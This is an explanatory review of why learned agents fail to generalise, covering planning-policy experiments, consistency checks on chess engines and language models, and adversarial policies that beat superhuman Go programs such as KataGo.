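In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) tested whether agents still fail to generalise when given a clear description of the world, as they should if reinforcement learning itself were the main obstacle. They used classical planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order, and described each state as a list of facts about objects, for example that one block is on another. Their network passes information between objects that appear in the same fact, so it works with any number of objects. The policy chooses between possible next states rather than actions, because the available actions change with the objects.

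An actor and critic were trained on small problems, and the policy was then tested on larger ones. In Blocks, for instance, the training problems had 4 to 7 blocks and the test problems had up to 17. The table gives the results for the method that considers every possible next state during training. In these tests, the policy always moved to the next state it rated most probable, excluding states it had already visited.

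| Domain | Task | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Build one tower | 23 of 23 |
| Blocks-multiple | Build several towers | 26 of 26 |
| Delivery | Carry objects to a target square | 24 of 24 |
| Gripper | Move balls between two rooms | 20 of 20 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 30 of 30 |
| Visitall | Visit squares on a grid | 24 of 24 |
| Reward | Collect rewards among obstacles | 12 of 15 |
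| Grid | Use keys to open doors and move other keys | 11 of 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 of 22 |
| Logistics | Move packages by truck and aeroplane | 8 of 22 |

The agent solved every problem in six of the ten domains. Since its critic bootstraps, bootstrapping does not always prevent a policy from generalising.

Ståhlberg and colleagues trace the failures in Logistics, Grid and Reward to limits in the network's design. In Logistics, the network can't compute whether a vehicle carrying a package is in the package's destination city, because this requires relating more objects at once than the design allows. Grid also requires such relations. In Reward, the network passes information between objects 30 times, so it can't calculate distances of more than 30 steps. If the nearest reward is further away, the agent can't determine which way to move.

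The training objective is also a problem in Logistics and Grid. Agents learn to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, but finding the shortest plan in these domains is so hard that no compact policy can do it for problems of every size. A simpler policy could solve them all with longer plans, but training penalises the extra steps.

The researchers tested this diagnosis in Logistics. When they added a fact stating whether each package was in the right city, the agent solved 91 per cent of the problems. When they also changed the objective to reaching the goal without going round in circles, it solved all of them. Where the shortest plans were known, the agent's were only 11 per cent longer. The researchers expected the same changes to work in Grid but had not yet managed to generate suitable training problems. Hard planning problems do not always cause failure, since the agent solved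 every problem in Blocks, where finding the shortest plan is also hard.

This is strong evidence that an agent can generalise when its network can represent the right distinctions. But the researchers gave the agent the objects and facts, whereas an agent that plays from the screen has to learn them. The study therefore can't show how much of a typical Procgen failure comes from the network's design and how much from misreading the screen.

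### States that the agent seldom visits

An agent learns from the states its behaviour leads to. As it improves, it may repeat one successful route and learn little about the rest of the environment. For example, an agent that always crosses a room along the top wall gets no practice near the bottom wall. If a new level starts it there, it may fail even though the room hasn't changed.

The planning experiments offer some support for this explanation. During training, the researchers normally picked a state at random and updated the policy and critic after one step before picking another. Picking states at random gives the agent a wider range of experience. When they let the agent continue for several steps before picking a new state, it did worse in Gripper. PPO, which usually learns from long sequences of its own play, also did worse.

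The Spanner failures may have a similar cause. An agent that reaches the nuts without enough spanners can't complete the task, so it needs to recognise such dead ends in advance. Ståhlberg and colleagues suggest that their agents encountered too few of them in training. When they replaced the critic's network with a table of exact values, which correctly marked every dead end, the agent solved all the test problems. But the table also removed every other error in the critic, so the experiment does not prove that too few dead ends in training caused the failures.

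In earlier experiments, random opening moves helped the Amidar agent on changed boards, and random actions during training helped CoinRun agents on new levels. These results suggest that agents explore too little, but they support the memorisation account just as much, because randomness also disrupts memorised sequences of moves.

**The indoor-training effect.** Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Indoor-Training Effect* that agents sometimes do better in a test when they train under different conditions from those of the test. This suggests that a lack of experience of the test conditions is not always an agent's main problem. The name comes from the idea that tennis players may learn the basics better indoors, away from the wind.

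Researchers built simple versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, and added random noise to the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The noise made some events possible that could not happen in the original game. They then compared two agents in the noisy game, one trained in it and one trained without noise. In several cases, the agent trained without noise scored higher, and its lead lasted until the end of training. The effect also appeared without artificial noise. In Pac-Man, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against the teleporting ones.

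To explain this, Bono and colleagues compared which actions the two agents had tried in each state. Where the agent trained without noise did worse, the two had typically explored parts of the game that differed more. Where it did at least as well, they had explored much the same parts. This suggests that training without noise can help as long as the agent still gets the experience it needs. However, as the paper defines them, the reported correlations (0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong) imply the opposite, that the agent trained without noise did better when exploration differed more, so the role of exploration is unclear.

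The main experiments used tables of values instead of neural networks, and Bono and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning. An agent that uses a table can't misread an image or wrongly change one state's value when updating another's, so neither problem can explain the effect. Noise may instead slow learning by making each experience a less reliable guide to an action's value. The finding is not a general argument against varied training, which helped the Hopper robot cope with changed physics.

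### Where the explanations disagree

Missing information and memorised details are complementary explanations. A small set of levels gives the agent too little information to learn how to play in general, but enough accidental detail to score well on those levels. If either explanation is right, training on more varied levels should help. In CoinRun, extra levels almost closed the gap between training and test scores, with no change to the network or the learning rule. The network and the learning rule therefore can't explain the gap on their own, although a smaller network needed more levels to close it.

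Adding levels does not help if they all share the same flaw, such as a coin that is always in the same place. Training on more small Logistics problems also would not help a network that can't represent where a package needs to go.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that an agent needs memory to learn from its mistakes in a new level, but Bertran and colleagues point out that memory can also help an agent recognise a training level and repeat what worked there. Both can be right, because an agent learns to use its memory for whatever earns reward in training. If it can succeed by recognising levels, it may never learn to recover from a failed first attempt.

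Adding a simple form of memory after training avoids this problem. In the planning study, a Logistics policy trained with a more standard method solved 3 of 22 problems when it chose next states at random according to its probabilities, and 17 when it always took the most probable state it had not yet visited. The network was the same in both tests, but keeping track of visited states stopped the agent from going round in circles. Memory may not explain all of the improvement, because the second test also replaced random choice with the most probable state. The agent could recover from its mistakes but still didn't know a good route, and its plans averaged about 77 times the shortest length where that was known.

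Memorised detail is the best-supported explanation for failures on new levels of the same game. Researchers have shown that agents can train on misleading cues alone, that removing these cues or weakening their influence improves play on new levels, and that agents trained on few levels can outscore better players on those levels. The case that missing information causes failure is strong in theory and in the guessing game, but less direct in video games. Structural limits clearly caused the failures in Logistics, where fixing them solved every problem. The evidence that the learning rule or poor exploration causes failure on new levels is more indirect. A better test would train DQN and PPO agents with the same network, levels and range of starting states. If DQN still generalised worse, the learning rule would be a more likely cause.

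## Does one agent judge equivalent positions alike?

A low score on new levels shows that an agent has failed, but not which of its judgements were wrong. Researchers have found wrong judgements even in superhuman chess programs by comparing the programs' evaluations of positions that must have the same value.

### Errors that need no answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. They look for a relation P between inputs that guarantees a relation Q between the correct answers. A model f is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

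P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In their example, a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the football World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win, so the forecaster should give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving it. If the forecaster gives 40 per cent, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. Here, P is the fact that winning requires surviving the group stage, and Q is the rule that the chance of surviving must be at least as high as the chance of winning.

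As with the Bellman equation, consistency is necessary for correct judgement but not sufficient. A chess program that rated every position as a certain draw would be consistent but useless. Breaking a consistency rule proves an error only if the rule really holds, so Fluri and colleagues mainly use rules without exceptions. They miss some errors as a result, but the violations they find are real errors.

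### Four checks for a chess program

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that combines a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. Leela evaluates a position by estimating the expected result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a win. For example, if the chances are 40 per cent for a win, 40 per cent for a draw and 20 per cent for a loss, the evaluation is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If the chance of a draw stays the same, a change of 0.5 in the evaluation means the chance of winning has changed by 25 percentage points.

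The forced-move check uses positions where the rules allow only one move, so making the move can't change who is winning. Leela evaluates each position from the perspective of the player to move, so its evaluation after the move should be the evaluation before it with the sign reversed.

The second check rotates or reflects the board. Direction matters in chess only because pawns move one way and castling, a joint move of king and rook, depends on their starting squares. In a position without pawns or castling, a quarter turn or a reflection does not change the result.

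Mirroring the colours turns any position into an equivalent one. White and Black swap set-ups, and the turn passes to the other colour, so the player to move faces the same problem as before.

The last check compares Leela's evaluation of a position with its evaluation after the move it recommends. An evaluation is supposed to assume best play by both sides, so playing the best move should hardly change it. This is the Bellman equation for a game with no reward until the end and no discounting. The rule is slightly looser than the others because uncertainty falls as the game goes on. Fluri and colleagues expect this to cause differences of around 1/N when N half-moves remain (about 0.02 with 50 left), and don't count such small differences as failures.

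For three of the checks, the researchers used 400,000 middle-game positions from games between masters. The board check needed positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 with four pieces on each side and recorded the largest change in evaluation across seven rotations and reflections. Leela used 400 search visits for each evaluation, in a set-up that removed nearly all randomness. The table gives the share of positions in which the evaluation changed by more than a given amount, and an approximate count for one of these shares.

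| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | Count above 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 20.2% | 0.6% | 1,200 | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 800 | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 200 | 0.01% |
| Colours mirrored | 0.4% | 0.01% | 40 | under 0.01% |

Leela usually judges equivalent positions alike, and large differences are rare. The rates for the board check are not directly comparable with the others, because that check uses artificial positions and each one had seven chances to fail.

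Some of the rare failures are severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0 per cent. The move was a blunder that allowed White to force checkmate, so in this case we can tell that the first evaluation was wrong. The error also affected Leela's choice of move, so it could have lost Black the game.

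### More search, and a better way to find failures

Leela is more consistent when it searches more. With a single visit, when the network evaluates the position without search, 11.2 per cent of recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.25. The share was 0.5 per cent with 100 visits, 0.2 per cent with 400 and 0.03 per cent with 3,200.

However, failures fall slowly as search increases. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 visits, reduced them by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counts as a failure. The relationship is nearly a straight line with both quantities on logarithmic scales. If it continued, a further tenfold reduction would take roughly 13 to 80 times as much search.

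A targeted search can also find more severe failures than random sampling does. Fluri and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm that starts with 1,000 random positions without pawns and selects those whose evaluation changes most when the board is rotated by 180 degrees. It exchanges pieces between the selected positions, makes small random changes and repeats these steps for up to 20 generations. They ran it against Leela with 1,600 visits and compared it with random sampling, using 50,000 positions for each method.

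Differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.09 per cent of the positions from the genetic search and 0.01 per cent of the random ones. One of two repeat runs of the genetic search found a difference above 1, while random sampling found none. Some of the failures it found may be close variants of one another, since the genetic search creates new positions from earlier ones. Even so, a low failure rate on random positions gives little protection against an opponent who searches for failures.

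### Is Leela superhuman at these settings?

Leela can examine thousands of positions in a few seconds, so some chess players doubt that it is superhuman when limited to 400 visits. If it isn't, the failures show only that Leela makes mistakes with a restricted search.

Fluri and colleagues chose 400 visits as a compromise between speed and superhuman strength. A rough estimate puts a 2021 version of Leela at about 3,000 rating points with only 100 visits, and no human has reached 2,900. The main finding also isn't limited to the 400-visit setting. With 3,200 visits, 0.03 per cent of recommended moves, or about 120 in 400,000, still changed the evaluation by more than 0.25.

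In the recommended-move check, no differences above 0.75 remained with 1,600 visits or more, and Fluri and colleagues did not test Leela beyond 3,200. Their results show that a program can be both superhuman and inconsistent with a modest amount of search, but they do not show how often Leela would make serious errors at full strength.

Stockfish, a leading program that searches in a different way, has been tested with deeper searches. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study that had found many inconsistencies in Stockfish. Software engineers call checks of this kind "metamorphic testing". The earlier study searched only 10 half-moves deep and included many random positions, endgames and chess puzzles. Martin and colleagues reproduced its results, then searched 20 half-moves deep on 21,000 positions from games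 played on the website Lichess. Almost no inconsistencies remained when they allowed evaluations to differ by up to 0.3 pawns.

Both changes affected the results. On the original positions, violations of the colour check became more common as depth increased. Evaluations that agreed at one depth could also disagree at the next. In a position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, Stockfish gave one side an advantage of 0.66 pawns at depth 20, but gave the same side an advantage of 2.17 pawns when the colours were mirrored. The two evaluations had agreed at depth 19 and agreed again at depth 21. The researchers also let Stockfish search for up to 15 minutes on a sample of 200 realistic positions, and in every case found a depth beyond which the violations stopped.

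### Unfinished search or a faulty network?

Martin and colleagues traced many of Stockfish's inconsistencies to the order in which it considers moves. Stockfish saves time by skipping lines of play that can't improve on one it has already found, so the order of the moves affects what it skips, and mirroring the board changes that order. At depth 10, forcing the order to match removed 95 per cent of the differences in random positions and about two-thirds of those in Lichess positions. At depth 20, it removed only about 10 and 5 per cent, respectively, though it reduced roughly half of the differences to less than 0.4.

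They call this behaviour "a feature, not a bug", because making the order symmetrical would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. That is a reasonable view of the code, but two different evaluations of equivalent positions can't both be right, and a person who stops the search at depth 20 may get the wrong one. Their explanation does change the diagnosis, because it means the inconsistency comes largely from an unfinished calculation, which more search can complete.

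Fluri and colleagues' tests of Stockfish also suggest that the amount of search affects consistency. They compared a version that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses rules written by experts, giving each enough search to match Leela's playing strength. Both versions failed all four checks, so inconsistency also occurs without learned evaluations. The version with handwritten rules was generally more consistent, but it needed to search about 4.1 million positions, compared with 81,000 for the neural version. When the researchers cut its search to 81,000, it became about as inconsistent as the neural version or more so, and much more so when they rotated the board. They couldn't compare either version's failure rates directly with Leela's, because Stockfish more readily scores a position as a certain win or loss, which inflates the differences.

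Leela's failures with a single visit come from the network, not from move order, because a single visit involves no search.

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, a larger version of it, and Connect Four. These games are solved, so the network's predictions can be compared with the correct value of every position. In noughts and crosses, the agent quickly learned to play perfectly with search, yet its network confidently predicted a loss in some winning positions and a win in some losing ones. The errors were largest in positions that the agent had rarely or never seen in training. They didn't show in its play because search let it choose the right moves without accurate values everywhere.

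Grupen and colleagues then used inconsistency to choose training examples. For each position that arises in training, their method generates rotated, reflected and colour-swapped copies, finds the one whose value estimate differs most from the original's, and adds it to the training data. Together with a change to how the agent selects moves in training, this reduced the average error in the value estimates by up to 55 per cent. They measured error against the true values, so the estimates became more accurate as well as more consistent.

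That distinction matters because a system that passes one check may still fail another. Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model, on questions about future events. When they told it to consider each question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between such pairs fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but those between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

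### Misreading the position

A model may also fail a check because it misreads the position. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on chess positions. Five of the six answered without reasoning first. The models received each position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row, and evaluated it in hundredths of a pawn. Two answers counted as consistent if they differed by no more than three pawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

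When positions without pawns were rotated by 180 degrees, no model was consistent on more than 10.6 per cent of 500 pairs. The models declined to evaluate 1,367 of the rotated positions, and in 1,324 of these cases they called a legal position illegal or impossible. In 818 cases, they gave the false reason that one side had more than one king. The models apparently misread the unfamiliar text, which means that many of these failures reveal little about how they judge chess. The positions themselves were also unusual, but the models declined only 355 of them before rotation.

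The models did better when the researchers mirrored the board, swapped the colours or described the position in ordinary language. Among pairs with two ordinary scores, the inconsistent share ranged from 13.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 40.9 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Both models failed almost completely on the 500 rotated pairs: DeepSeek Chat was consistent on 1.6 per cent and GPT-5.1 on 2.8 per cent. Their average differences, about 10 pawns for DeepSeek and 25 for GPT-5.1, are a misleading comparison because they cover different numbers of pairs. DeepSeek's average covers only 32 pairs, because the others included a refusal or a claim of forced checkmate, while GPT-5.1's covers 366.

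### Extra stones in Go

Rotations and colour swaps preserve a position's value exactly. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, tested Go programs with a looser kind of equivalence. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A stone placed inside territory that one player already controls often achieves nothing, so adding it should not change who is winning or which move is best.

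The researchers added either one stone or one of each colour. They counted an addition as meaningless if it changed the chance of winning estimated by KataGo, the strongest of their programs, by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. KataGo ran with 800 search visits. The added stones might cause errors in KataGo's network too, so the researchers also made its search include the move that had been best before the change.

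They then looked for two kinds of failure. In one, the tested program's estimate of the winning chance was roughly right before the change and wrong by at least 50 percentage points afterwards. In the other, the program switched from a good move to one that reduced the winning chance by at least 50 points. The table gives the share of 19 games in which they found at least one such failure in KataGo.

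| Search visits | Wrong estimate: one stone | Wrong estimate: up to two | Wrong move: one stone | Wrong move: up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

With KataGo at 50 visits, adding up to two stones produced a wrong estimate in 11 of the 19 games and a wrong move in 13. A game counted if even one of its possible altered positions, about 600,000 on average, caused a failure, so these figures don't measure the share of positions that caused failures. More search helped, as it did with Leela, but the experiment did not test KataGo with more than 50 visits.

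In one example, Black could capture a large group of white stones. After the researchers added two meaningless stones elsewhere, KataGo, playing Black, instead saved four of its own stones and gave up far more territory, which an amateur can see is a mistake.

Three amateur players examined 100 of the altered positions. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of them, and accepted the rest after longer thought and discussion. They recognised all of the new moves as mistakes when a network played without search, but could confirm only 70 per cent when it used search. This evidence is less strict than a failed rotation check because it depends partly on the judgement of KataGo and of human players.

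The failures often happened because the networks relied too heavily on the most recent move. The added stones came last in the game record, so they drew the networks' attention away from the part of the board that mattered. Lan and colleagues tested a remedy that averages the network's move probabilities over two versions of the record, one of which ends with different moves. For KataGo's network without search, this reduced the share of games with a wrong move from 84 to 58 per cent with one added stone, and from 100 to 89 per cent with up to two.

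Stronger programs were not always harder to mislead. KataGo beat Leela Zero, a related Go program, in more than 99 per cent of games when both used 800 visits, but its value estimates were less robust than Leela Zero's. KataGo's choice of moves, however, was more robust than that of the other three programs tested.

Lan and colleagues created these positions by editing game records, and had no systematic way to lead a program into them during play. Other researchers have beaten Go programs by training opponents to exploit the programs' weaknesses.

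## Why do superhuman Go programs misread positions that amateurs understand?

Strong Go programs also misjudge positions that arise in real play. The best-known case is from the five-game match in 2016 between the Go master Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero.

### AlphaGo's delusions

AlphaGo won the first three games. In the fourth, Lee played a surprising stone at move 78, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, the program's value network estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70 per cent at move 79, and the estimate collapsed only at move 87 (NPR, 2016). AlphaGo never recovered, and resigned.

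David Silver, who developed AlphaGo's algorithm, calls such errors "delusions". In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, an interview with Silver in Communications of the ACM, the word means a persistent hole in a program's evaluation that leads it to make mistakes. Research on learning and planning uses the word in stricter, technical senses. Silver's team started with a set of 100 positions that produced delusions. AlphaZero, once trained, judged all 100 correctly without special training on them. When the team repeated the training from new random weights, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. Silver concluded that the more designers trust trial-and-error learning to correct a system's errors, the fewer delusions the system has.

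Self-play could correct a program's misjudgement of a position. If the program overrates a position, it will tend to play into it and lose, and the loss lowers the estimate. But this only works if the program reaches such positions in its games against itself, and if its opponent, which is the same program, can win from the other side.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for positions where self-play had left errors uncorrected. They targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo using only legal moves.

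AlphaZero's search predicts the opponent's moves as if the opponent were AlphaZero. The adversary's search instead uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it can look for moves that KataGo answers badly. The adversary started from random weights, learned only from its own turns, and played stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed while the adversary still had stray stones inside KataGo's territory, and under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, that territory didn't count. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost 247 this way. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 per cent. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost every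 game.

They trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness involving the capture of stones. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) explain the capture rule in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to the group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. Most groups branch like a tree, but a cyclic group loops round and joins itself, usually with enemy stones inside the loop.

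Wang and colleagues analyse a game in which KataGo played with 1,600 search visits. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead (certain to be captured) to a normal player. KataGo's stones gradually formed a ring around it. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere and lost the whole ring. Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move.

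The table shows how often this adversary beat KataGo, without the change to its passing.

| KataGo's search visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move, even on a powerful home computer.

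The adversary is a poor player. A Go novice on the team beat it with both colours, and after more than 2,300 games in a month on a public server, it settled at about the level of a beginner. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is good evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness in KataGo rather than being better at Go. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

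Other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves. People do better because they can adapt the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the server. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

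### What KataGo gets wrong about circles

In a typical loss, KataGo's value estimate stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, then collapses, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring. AlphaGo's estimate in the game against Lee was less extreme and took eight moves to fall.

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones to test whether the ring itself causes the error. In one pair, based on a real game, changing the colour of one stone breaks the ring. This changes the score by at most one point and doesn't affect who is winning, which groups can survive or what the best next moves are, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently. The comparison resembles Fluri and colleagues' symmetry tests of chess programs, except that the two Go positions are only nearly equivalent.

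The researchers also compared the network's internal activity on the two boards. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, more than halfway through the network, two or three channels differed across the whole board. Earlier layers did not show this pattern. The same channels differed between this network and a later version that had trained on cyclic positions. Moving a nearby stone did not produce the board-wide difference when the ring was already broken.

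These channels therefore respond to the closed ring, but they may not be the source of the error. The later version's activity starts to differ clearly from the original's a few layers earlier, at around layer 21. The researchers also did not test whether changing the channels directly would make KataGo judge the ring correctly. Bush and colleagues did run this kind of test on the Sokoban agent's plans.

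### Why searching further is not enough

Search can correct a bad estimate if it reaches the point where the error becomes obvious, which here is the capture of the ring. Pelrine picked ten positions from lost games, each the last in which KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen the wrong move in these positions with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight of the ten.

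Those games came from an adversary that had trained only against weak search. The final adversary had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, and it sets slower traps. When it beat KataGo with 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The researchers then gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five. KataGo's search uses most of its visits on moves that the network favours, so if the network rates the ring as safe, the search presumably gives few visits to the moves that capture it.

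### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness. They judged each defence by training new adversaries against the defended program, because beating an old adversary shows only that the program has learned to resist that one.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began defending the program by starting some of its self-play training games from hand-picked positions with cyclic groups. These games made up 0.08 per cent of the total at first and later a few tenths of a per cent. The resulting program no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues attacked the versions from December 2023 and May 2024.

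Over nine rounds of attack and defence, the researchers alternately trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary and trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. In the defence rounds, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. With 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of games against each adversary it trained on.

KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from neighbouring points, whereas a transformer can combine information from any two points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based program from scratch through self-play. It won two of three games against professionals and, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, is just short of superhuman with 32,768 visits.

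The table shows the win rates of newly trained adversaries. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary, and any earlier adversary it was built from, with the computation used to train the program it attacked.

| Defended program | Adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
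| Known positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
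| Nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All but one of these adversaries still attack cyclic groups. The rings differ in size, position on the board and the shape of the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can answer all the main variants by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. The defended programs had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning this general answer.

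The defences did make attacks harder. None of the new adversaries matched the original's 97.3 per cent win rate at 4,096 visits, and the separately trained adversary nearly always lost to the nine-round program at that level. But the nine-round program's training made it weaker in ordinary play, and with equal search it lost 66 per cent of its games to the undefended KataGo it had started from. The May 2024 version of KataGo did worse in these tests than the December 2023 version, despite having had more defensive training, but the two versions faced different adversaries, so this doesn't show that its defence had weakened.

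The high training compute in the transformer's row is also misleading, because the transformer had only a small fraction of KataGo's training and its adversary started from the original adversary, which had taken far more computation to train. The additional training needed to beat the transformer took less computation than training the transformer.

The gift attack exploits a different kind of error. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones in a position where it could normally capture one back, but here the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence research, KataGo's developer reported that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the repetition rule, although that rule decides who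 wins. The same shape is common and harmless in ordinary games, so he suspects that the network has learned to treat it as always harmless. Search corrects this error more easily than the cyclic one because the trap takes only two or three moves.

### Why does the error survive training?

Wang and colleagues report an explanation that Wu proposed for the cyclic error. A convolutional network passes information about liberties along a group from one stone to the next. This can produce a reasonable count in a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the information travels all the way round, and the network counts the same liberties again because it can't distinguish them from new ones. A ring with four liberties might then look as safe as an ordinary group with eight or twelve.

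According to a comment that Tseng and colleagues attribute to KataGo's developer, on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, a simple counting rule of this kind would work in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. Training therefore rarely rewards the network for learning a more complicated rule that also works for rings. The Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle for much the same reason. The commenter was more than 70 per cent confident that the main causes were the convolutional design and a shortage of examples.

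The one-stone comparisons support part of this explanation, because they show that KataGo's judgement depends on whether the ring is closed, but not that it counts liberties twice. KataGo also receives liberty counts in its input, so the network doesn't have to work out every count.

The transformer results suggest that the convolutional design is not the only cause of the error. In a transformer, information doesn't have to pass from stone to stone, but the program still misjudged rings, even on boards as small as 11 by 11. The original adversary also won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer with 512 visits, without any training against it. However, Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. Network design may also affect how serious the error is, since they cite a study in which a network combining the two designs resisted cyclic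 attacks better than a purely convolutional one, though it remained vulnerable.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If both sides rate a ring as safe, neither has much reason to surround it, so the ring survives and the result appears to confirm the estimate. In theory, an idealised form of self-play produces a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently did not.

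Cyclic groups are also rare in self-play, and KataGo's developer points out in his comment on *Beyond the Board* that they vary enormously. The ring can be large or small, the stones inside it may be safe or doomed, and the group may be racing to capture another before it is captured itself. KataGo learns a great deal about such races between ordinary groups, but not enough of this carries over to cyclic ones.

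There is some direct evidence that lack of experience matters. Two months after KataGo's training began to include cyclic positions, its predictions in many of them had changed a lot, so the network could learn to judge at least some rings better. But the nine-round program played many more games involving rings and still lost to new variants, so more examples help but so far have not produced a rule that covers all rings.

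The evidence that self-play causes these misreadings is weaker, because it comes mainly from ruling out the convolutional design. All the programs in these experiments learned largely through self-play, so the experiments don't compare it with another method. A better test would be to train an equally strong program against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did for the video game *StarCraft II*. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods of this kind but did not try them.

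### Do these results contradict Silver?

Silver's observation and the KataGo results can both be true. His team already had the 100 positions when they tested AlphaZero, and a perfect score on known errors is weak evidence about unknown ones. With modest search, the nine-round version of KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary in the series, so it would probably have done well on positions from those games. But it still lost more than half of its games to the next adversary at 4,096 visits.

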